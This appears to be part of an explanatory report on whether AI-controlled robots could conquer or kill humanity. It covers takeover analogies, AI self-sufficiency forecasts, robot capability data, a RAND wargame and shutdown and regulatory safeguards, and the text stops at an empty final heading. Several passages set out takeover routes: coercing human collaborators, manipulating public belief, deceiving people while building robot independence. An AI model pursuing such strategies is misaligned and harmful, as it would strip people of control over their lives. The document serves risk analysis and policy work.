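Robots might win a war even if they could never kill everyone. The number of deaths does not reliably predict who wins, because people sometimes surrender after small losses or hold out through enormous ones. Leningrad, for example, did not surrender during the Second World War, even though hundreds of thousands of civilians died in the siege.

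The Existential Risk Observatory bases its reply to RAND on a counterexample, the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands capitulated. The Observatory argues that conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. It argues that an AI could do the same and, once in control, could cause extinction by any method and at any speed it liked.

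Applying the Dutch ratio to the whole world gives about 1.05 million deaths, which is roughly Maas and colleagues' minimum for a global catastrophe and about one eight-thousandth of the deaths extinction would require. If the ratio held, the difficulty of killing the last isolated communities would not protect against a takeover, because the AI could leave them alone.

The Observatory adds that an AI might not need to rely on force alone. It could manipulate what people believe through social media and the press until they saw no reason to resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it could not do itself. The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods that RAND chose. It thinks Vermeer's team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are.

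The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismisses the worst-case arguments as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

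A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a computer without knowing which moves it will make, so a missing detail does not refute a warning. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI without robots would start at a disadvantage. The Observatory concedes that calculation can do little to prove or disprove its scenario. The historical example is therefore important, because it is the article's most concrete evidence.

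### How far the Dutch example goes

The bombing of Rotterdam was only part of the invasion. By then, German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. The deaths in Rotterdam ended a battle that the Dutch were already losing to a much larger army, which could then stay and hold the country. The surrender was also incomplete, because the government had escaped to London and continued the war from there.

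An AI would need something to do that army's job. Excluding drones, the world has hundreds of thousands of powerful, mobile robots, which is at most one for every several thousand people, and they belong to many owners. Drones can frighten and kill people, but one with twenty minutes of battery life cannot guard a building all night.

Human collaborators could fill the gap. Germany governed the occupied Netherlands largely through Dutch officials and police, and an AI might likewise get people to enforce its orders by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Its rule would then depend on their obedience. Alt and colleagues expect robots to remove this weakness from coups.

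Control of the whole world would be much harder to win than control of one country, and much harder to reverse. No single government could surrender for the entire world, so an AI would have to defeat or deceive nearly 200 of them, including nine with nuclear weapons, and success in one country would alert the others. But after a worldwide takeover, no outside army could end it the way Allied armies ended the occupation of the Netherlands in 1945.

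### A population that still runs the power stations

In the Observatory's scenario, unlike the ones RAND studied, an AI conquers people but leaves them alive. It would not immediately need to operate without them, because they could keep running the power stations, mines and chip factories it depended on. This kind of takeover could therefore happen with far fewer robots than extinction would require, and perhaps sooner.

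But it assumes that people would go on doing this work. Engineers at a power station that supplied the AI would have more leverage than the inhabitants of Rotterdam did, because an AI that bombed them would cut off its own electricity. The AI would have to watch everyone who knew how to disconnect it, stop them from acting together, and make its threats believable without carrying out too many of them.

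In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation. The Germans responded by blocking food shipments to the west of the country, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. They also brought in their own railway staff to keep military trains running. The strike lasted until the liberation. A conquered workforce can therefore refuse to work, but a ruler can punish it severely. Unlike Germany, an AI would have no workers of its own kind to replace the strikers, except robots, so it would otherwise need other people it controlled.

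An AI that took control without killing everyone could rely on people to keep it running, but it would need machines to do their jobs before it killed them. The Observatory answers, in a discussion below the article, that the AI could wait and order people to build whatever it lacked. It could also order one part of the population to kill another, as rulers have done in many genocides. This could plausibly kill most of humanity, but perpetrators expect to survive, and machines would have to kill the last of them.

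A long occupation would carry risks for the AI, because people would have time to organise, sabotage equipment or find a flaw in the system that rules them. The AI would also need a reason to kill people who were useful to it and no longer a threat. The Observatory says only that extinction could follow "if desired", so its argument for extinction depends on the AI having a motive as well as taking control.

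One reader complained that the reply unfairly changes the question, because RAND deliberately considered only extinction. The complaint is a fair defence of RAND's narrower finding, since an example of a country that surrendered and survived does not show that killing everyone is easier than Vermeer's team thought. But that finding does not rule out disempowerment.

The Observatory's argument is therefore a stronger case for permanent disempowerment than for extinction. But the Observatory would still have to show that an AI's rule could last. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would remain at risk from them until robots could do the work.

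## Could robots and the AI behind them keep going without people?

RAND's extinction study listed the ability to operate without people among its four requirements. AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and people still do most of the work of supplying these. A self-sufficient AI would need machines that could do all of that work.

### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

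AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI would probably doom itself by killing everyone. Its essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts answers that the AI could lose too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make spare parts for them. The chips that AI models run on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

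A very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts replies that the AI's future would then depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't remove the risk, since most people have good hands and still find skilled work hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade the experts to keep working, but it would need the relevant people all over the world to cooperate, not just a small group it chose.

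The argument that dependence on people gives an AI a reason to wait before killing them applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Such dependence is no protection against a reckless AI. An AI might fail to think ahead, or it might kill people and then itself, as people sometimes do. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), one reader imagines a system that acts out the part of an evil AI, seizes computers, communications and power, and later needs a repair when nobody is left to make it.

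### How an AI might escape its dependence

Another LessWrong reader replied that an AI able to kill everyone at once would have foreseen that it depended on people and made itself independent first. This is probably right about a very clever AI, but it would still have to do so while people were alive to notice. The same reader thought this might take a year or two of rapid self-improvement, with help from people the AI had deceived, rather than a few days.

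The AI could also keep some people working, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's takeover scenario. One reader expects this to be the quickest and least resource-intensive route for an AI whose goal is to expand, possibly for several human generations. A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans*, a similar essay, adds that people could be disempowered for a while before they die.

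Or the AI could settle for simpler technology. Companies design today's chip plants to make very fast chips at low cost, but an AI without competitors might accept slow chips that were easier to make. Until it learned to make them, it could salvage existing chips and run them on solar panels, which last for decades. But the supply of old chips would run down, and its robots would also need new motors, batteries and sensors. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complains that the essay overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never considers the problem from the AI's side. The criticism is fair, but partial solutions like these are still far from a working industry.

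Alexey Turchin doubts that drone swarms alone could threaten humanity's existence, but he argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI would need robots to survive without people. Many stories of sudden extinction rely on nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines copy themselves quickly and in secret. Turchin supposes that neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman AI is possible, and concludes that an AI could still kill everyone and survive if it first gained control of one country with people's help, then built enough robots there to replace human labour. Without those robots, it could rule over living people, but killing everyone would destroy it too.

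Turchin's scenario needs less exotic technology but would be much harder to hide. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and other countries could attack it before it was ready. He guesses that building it might take around a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty, but he gives no calculation.

### The work that machines would have to take over

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test of self-sufficiency for AI. A population of AI systems, with its supporting machinery, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Passing the test depends on what people have already built as well as on what AI knows. An AI that knew how to repair a power line might still fail if there were no robots to do it.

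Robots would have to keep the grid running and repair the buildings that house the chips. To make new chips, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns. They would also need to build data centres and power stations, and to build and maintain the robots that do all this work. Cotra adds that, in the longer run, the AI population would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

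Machines already do parts of this work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that thousands of driverless haulage trucks operate in mines with little human oversight. But in a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that every major sector of the economy would still produce nothing if people stopped working in it. A tractor greatly increases what a farmer can grow but harvests nothing by itself. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely produce something without people. If machines reached adequacy in producing AI, they would be barely self-sufficient.

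Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, from self-repair to raw material extraction, and suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. The list is useful, but the estimate is weak because Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate each technology's difficulty on a five-level scale whose top level he had defined as problems that may take over a century.

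### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, presents two forecasts, decades apart, of when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, of the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of one within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

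Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly earlier robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them is much bigger now, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. After someone builds a humanoid that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

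In her forecast, Cotra assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also thinks that very intelligent AI might bypass robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new technology of that kind could take decades. Neither can point to much evidence about such machines, though there is a good deal about robots.

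### What robots can do in 2026

Humanoid robots are not yet very useful, and Cotra suspects that their AI limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. He notes that the human hand has many touch sensors, and that a human body can work for decades while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

Recent studies find serious limits in robot software. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots can pick up thousands of kinds of objects with over 99% reliability, but that few robots have transferred a skill to new objects or places. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of robot foundation models, one model completed 53.9% of tasks in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Success rates were often near zero for plugging in a charger or driving a screw, although the models got partway.

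Robots do even worse at household work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, but eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the test as BEHAVIOR-1K, which is a simulation. Trials with physical robots are not much more encouraging. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots on simple jobs such as peeling an orange, and they succeeded 52% of the time, usually taking four to ten times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026). Even the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people only a few minutes.

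Better software can improve results without any change to the robot, which supports Cotra's view. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested a system that improves its own control programs. On layouts it had not seen, its success rate rose from 9% to 82% for fastening screws and from 41% to 59% for folding clothes. But it stayed at 29% for making toast and at zero for putting away a laptop and headphones. The programs used depth images from a simulator, so real objects may be harder.

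Reasoning can help as well. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a physical robot running the model π0.5 moved a computer mouse correctly in all five trials when the instruction named it, but failed all five when the instruction described it as the thing that controls a cursor. A system with a reasoning layer succeeded every time. Five trials are very few, though. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials.

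The general-purpose models behind chatbots cannot yet control a robot well by themselves. *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), gave such models direct control of several simulated robots. The best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a robotic arm, and none got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models managed less than one. They did much better when they supervised a separate model trained to move the robot. An AI in a data centre would therefore probably depend on robot foundation models to do its physical work.

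Lee is right that robots' bodies have limits too. Understanding AI reports that a Unitree G1 can work for five to 15 minutes before it has to cool down for ten. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. At Agility Robotics, a few robots that had been working for some time began falling over when they crouched. Over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had been bending, until crouching disconnected a cable. The company's engineers traced the fault, but a robot workforce without people would have to diagnose such problems itself.

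It is harder to say whether hands or software are holding robots back. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which discusses Google DeepMind's figures, reports that a two-fingered gripper succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions, while a five-fingered hand managed 40% with a ziplock bag and 36% at a screwing task. Better software might get more out of the same hand, though. Remote control helps separate the two explanations because a person controls the robot's body. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under remote control, so their bodies, though not their software, were good enough for bartending, which is a much easier test than rebuilding an engine.

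Robots run longest in narrow factory jobs. According to AgiBot figures in IIoT World (2026), a robot that loads tablets into testing equipment completed over 140 hours of continuous operation, with a success rate above 99.9% and downtime below 4%. At about 3,000 tablets a shift, a 99.9% success rate means around three failures per shift, and 4% downtime is almost an hour a day. Two of Figure's robots logged over 1,250 hours at BMW in 11 months, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (2026) reports a total of over 65,000 hours for Agility's Digit robots across all customers.

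Those totals do not show how often the robots broke down or how often people had to step in. Rivière and Denain report that a DYNA Robotics robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, while Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months but needed remote operators in many unusual situations. The difference fits the general pattern, since folding napkins is a much more predictable task than cleaning an office building.

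### How quickly robots could multiply

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. Going from one million capable robots to one billion would take about ten doublings. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated doubling times for yearly production from the trend between 2022 and 2025. The last column below is an illustrative calculation that assumes the same pace continues.

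| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Ten doublings would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months | 28 years |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months | 82 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Makers' promises are no more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla alone planned to build at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times Denain and Rivière's estimate of world production in 2025.

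Demand, factories and parts determine how fast robot production can grow. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. A surge in demand could make production grow faster. The Second World War raised the yearly growth in American fighter plane output from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

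Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and production surges. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. By these estimates, Turchin's one-year guess looks far too short, although he imagines robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out.

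Robots also wear out. As an illustration, if a fleet lost 20% of its remaining robots each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after 3.1 years and about 11% would be left after ten. If the world made 10 million humanoids a year and losses stayed at 20%, the fleet would level off at 50 million, when it would lose as many robots each year as it gained. Maintaining a billion would take 200 million new robots a year, 12,500 times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025.

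Without people, the robots would have to make those replacements themselves. Suppose that half of them do this work and 20% still wear out each year. If one robot needs a year to make another, including the work in mines and parts factories as well as final assembly, the fleet grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 2.6 years. If it needs two years, growth drops to 5% and doubling takes 14 years. At three years, the robots wear out faster than they can replace themselves, and the fleet shrinks. Small improvements in durability or productivity could therefore determine whether a robot economy grows or dies out, which is why Lee emphasizes repairs so heavily.

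### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with enough good robots, an AI might not know how to run everything. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. This is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and rarely write down.

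Cotra answers that companies may train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, or that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating a chip plant would save much, because he expects machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, so anything that helped build more plants would be valuable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that this incentive may not extend to the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the work at those suppliers.

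There is some evidence that AI can rediscover how things work. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a test in which AI agents rewrote a program after only giving it inputs and seeing its outputs. Clark suggests that very smart agents might copy industrial civilisation in a similar way. But a program responds at once and an agent can query it thousands of times, whereas a mistake in a chip plant may take weeks to show up and ruin expensive materials. Recent claims about robots are more relevant. Understanding AI reports that Generalist and Skild AI both announced models in August 2026 that can learn a new task from a single demonstration. If independent tests confirm this, Cotra's second answer becomes more plausible, though a demonstration still requires somebody who knows how to do the task.

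### The evidence each side would watch

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to measure over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoids that companies make and the progress of general-purpose robot models. If those models stopped improving, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would track the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. If the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, that would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines to suit the robots.

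Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised robots. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work at TSMC or in power stations as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and hiring people for the rest. The economics currently support Lee's view. The Robot Report notes that the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots.

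The last few per cent of the work could still require a great many people. Lee argues that if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do what its robots can't. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track that number as it falls. She thinks the difference between a million and a thousand is very important, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who would help it willingly or under threat.

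## Could people detect such a failure and stop it?

A robot workforce that could replace the people AI depends on would take years to build, and people who noticed could interrupt the work. An attack with hijacked robots might leave them only minutes to respond. In both cases, people would have to detect the problem, work out who or what was behind it, stop the machines and restore whatever had broken down. They could fail at any one of these steps even if they succeeded at others. For example, they might identify who hijacked a robot but be unable to stop it.

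### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot failure is often easier to notice than a software failure because it happens in front of people. When a driverless taxi stops in the middle lane of a ring road, somebody soon phones the police. But a single stopped taxi looks like an ordinary breakdown. Recognising a common cause requires seeing many reports together, which often only the manufacturer or the fleet operator can do.

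Detection fails when dangerous behaviour looks normal, as with Al Nahian and colleagues' tampered planners. It can also fail because nobody is responsible for watching. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Jackson also draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. In these systems, a fault in one part quickly affects others, and operators have little spare time or capacity to understand it. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse because they act fast.

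Suppose a fault starts in one robot and the number of affected robots doubles every hour. There would be about 1,000 after ten hours and about a million after 20. A manufacturer that noticed the fault at 1,000 robots would have ten hours before it reached a million, or ten minutes if the number doubled every minute. A bad update that reached every robot at once would leave no time to contain the spread, although people could still limit what the robots did next.

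A new European law should reveal some failures sooner. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. In the example above, even the early warning could come too late. If the manufacturer learned of the fault when 1,000 robots were affected, the number could reach a million within 10 hours.

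The duty to report covers products already on the market, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that manufacturers don't have to search their older products for problems. The act's security requirements for products don't take effect until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Robots sold before then will generally be exempt from those requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them.

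### Finding out who is responsible

Investigators can trace an attack if the robots keep reliable records and the companies involved share them. An attacker can hinder the investigation by altering the records or working through someone else's machines. A government may then have to respond before it knows who attacked.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people handled this problem in a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Four groups played the same scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

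The 50 participants included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely by group. All 11 players in the fourth group were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and started to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

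The players' preferred response depended on who or what was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

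They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Such measures make it less urgent to identify who is responsible, but they don't remove the need to do so quickly.

The other main finding was that players in all four runs doubted that the government could carry out a wide-scale shutdown and didn't know which systems it could switch off selectively. They lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn.

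A role-playing exercise can show what decision-makers would ask for but not have. Four groups with different backgrounds all found that they didn't know their shutdown options, which is reasonable evidence that the United States lacked a well-known plan. Smith and colleagues also argue that such exercises help when researchers don't yet know which factors matter most, as with very advanced AI.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether people would lose. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the agents spread around the world regardless of what the players had decided a week earlier. Nobody tried to switch off a real robot. The players were officials and researchers. Engineers at robot companies might have known of other options. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.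 Comparing them with these four runs would help show which preparations changed the players' decisions, though not whether the decisions would work.

### Switching off one robot

An off switch works best when it doesn't depend on the software it is meant to stop. A voice command or phone app may fail along with the robot, but a physical switch that cuts power to the motors works without the AI or an internet connection.

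But a person has to reach the switch. According to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, a humanoid lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing, collapsed and made seizure-like movements. Trained staff had to pin it down to switch it off. An elderly person living alone with a 70-kilogram robot might not manage that.

Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A robot vacuum cleaner just stops, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so without power it may fall on someone, and a drone may drop out of the sky. Vermeer and colleagues therefore propose that a malfunctioning robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then move to a safe area and shut down. This is safer than collapsing on the spot, but it requires the robot's sensors and at least some of its software to still work. A well-designed robot would need both a controlled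 stop for ordinary faults and a power cut for when the controlled stop fails.

### Switching off a fleet

A manufacturer may be able to stop every robot it has sold with one command, far faster than owners could. But anyone who gains control of this command can also stop every robot. The command should therefore have its own channel, separate from the one that updates the robots, and that channel should only be able to stop them, not steer them. An intruder could still cause a crisis by stopping the robots. Driverless taxis caused harm in Wuhan and San Francisco by stopping.

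Deciding to stop a fleet is also harder than deciding to stop one robot, because many people may depend on the fleet. A nurse can switch off a misbehaving delivery robot and carry the medicines instead, but if every hospital in the country has to switch off its robots, there may be too few staff free to take over the deliveries.

Being able to shut down only the robots that may be compromised gives a government more time, and makes it more willing to act while it is still unsure. Suppose a country relies on 50,000 driverless trucks to supply its shops. Hijackers take over 1,000 of them, and nobody can tell which ones. Stopping all 50,000 would end the danger on the roads, but the shops would run out of food in three days unless people could drive the trucks. If investigators found that all the hijacked trucks were among 5,000 of one model, officials could stop those and keep 90% of the fleet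 running.

To shut down robots selectively, a government needs to know which robots are in use, where they are and who can stop them. The players in RAND's exercise wanted arrangements with manufacturers in place before a crisis. Many manufacturers are abroad, possibly in a country the government suspects of the attack. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in case an attacker had compromised the software. Two groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights, since a government could use the power to stop cars remotely against people it dislikes.

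### Restoring what has stopped

After a shutdown, people have to restore essential services without causing the same failure again. This requires clean copies of the software, a way to check each robot before it restarts, and workers who can do the work by hand in the meantime. Recovery will fail if the copies carry the same flaw, or if the robots had taken over the repair work and nobody remembers how to do it.

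Players in all four runs of the exercise wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care. One group added that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another trusted way to reach companies and allies. A copy of the recovery plan would also have to be kept off the affected network.

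Earlier work cited by Jackson gives some reason for optimism about recovery. It put the costs of plausible AI incidents at anything from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well below a national or global catastrophe. But that work relied on comparisons with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. An intelligent opponent, unlike a flood, might attack the crews repairing the damage, so the comparisons are better evidence about accidents than about a deliberate and continuing attack.

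### The restrictions RAND proposes

Much of the work of detecting and stopping such a failure would be easier if robots were less capable or harder to hijack. Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection: safe design, security rules, and legal limits on what robots can do or where they can go.

Safe design includes limiting a robot's speed, strength and range of motion. A robot that helps lift elderly people, for example, might have a weaker grip so that it can't pinch them. Vermeer and colleagues would give a robot only the abilities its job requires, and would leave out arms if it has nothing to pick up. They acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot more dangerous also make it more valuable, so these limits make it less useful. They also concede that this layer works mainly with responsible manufacturers.

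Vermeer and colleagues propose security rules that would stop mobile robots from accepting wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller. A human overseer would have an encrypted connection for steering a robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. They accept that such rules would involve practical trade-offs, and they already suggest an exception for the convenience of passengers in driverless cars. The overseer's connection would also be a target for attackers. And if updates were allowed only over a wired connection, as they propose, a company couldn't repair a robot in an emergency if it stayed away from its charging station.

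The legal limits would be the most restrictive layer. Vermeer and colleagues would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots controlled by AGI for civilian use, and would keep all robots out of places such as military command centres. They also suggest banning or carefully regulating, in some sensitive settings, robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run an AGI model. These robots also have the greatest economic value, and Vermeer and colleagues conclude that few, if any, such restrictions would avoid economic costs.

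Bans would also be hard to enforce. Malicious manufacturers would ignore them, and legitimate ones could follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. There may also be too many robots for inspectors to check.

Limits on a robot's own computing power are particularly hard to assess. A robot that relies on a model in a data centre is easier to stop because the company can cut the connection, but it is also vulnerable to cloud failures. The limits would probably be worthwhile for a household robot that can stop safely, but not for a driverless car.

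### What laws and standards require

Existing rules deal mainly with accidents involving individual machines. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues reviewed civilian rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union and found three important gaps in safety policy.

One gap is certification before sale. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a robot not to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That is easy to check for a robot arm in a cage, but much harder for a humanoid that can go anywhere in a house. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locks to judge such a robot, and note that it isn't clear who should regulate it. They also found few reliable tests of the AI in robots and no laws requiring companies to use them.

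The remaining gap is monitoring after sale. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine "at all times" to keep it safe, but Perlo and colleagues point out that this could mean either intervening while the robot moves or sending it an update later. It is also unclear whether the user, the government or somebody else should do the monitoring.

Investigators would need records for attribution, and the rules on keeping them are also confusing. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, but a company that kept the data for a year would seem to satisfy both.

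They also note that no policy settles whether a robot should be allowed to build other robots. This gap matters most for the long-term danger that AI could become self-sufficient.

The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. HMS Networks, in its guide for machine makers, describes a requirement that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to receive information about it remotely and stop it safely. This would help with both detection and shutdown.

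In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved most of the rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. This should reduce the overlap that Perlo and colleagues criticised. But the European Commission still has to write the new AI safety requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation could be in force for about a year and a half without them.

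Technical standards are also incomplete. BSI, the British standards body, notes that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless factory trucks don't cover the hazards of robots that have to balance. ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a standard for these robots, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would end around mid-2028. The standard covers only workplaces that restrict public access, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home.

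A separate standard for service robots covers robots used in homes. Perlo and colleagues cite its new edition as a 2025 standard, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. China may be further ahead. According to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, China is the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids, but Robot Today is a trade website, so the claim needs confirmation from an official source.

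These rules should prevent some accidents and make many robots easier to stop. They would do much less against an attacker who ignored them. The ISO draft for balancing robots also excludes military ones.

### The case that people would win

An attacker has to keep the robots supplied with power and parts, so people can cut off those supplies and wait for the robots to stop. Without chargers, most of a hostile fleet of humanoids would stop moving within the day. Any robots still running would need spare parts, which today come from factories that people run.

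People also far outnumber robots. Many important controls are still local and manual, so someone at a power station can open a circuit breaker, and someone at a warehouse can lock the door, without needing a computer's authorization. People in different places can try different methods and copy whatever works.

Having many people would help less if they got in one another's way. In two runs of RAND's exercise, the players discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

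### The case that they would not

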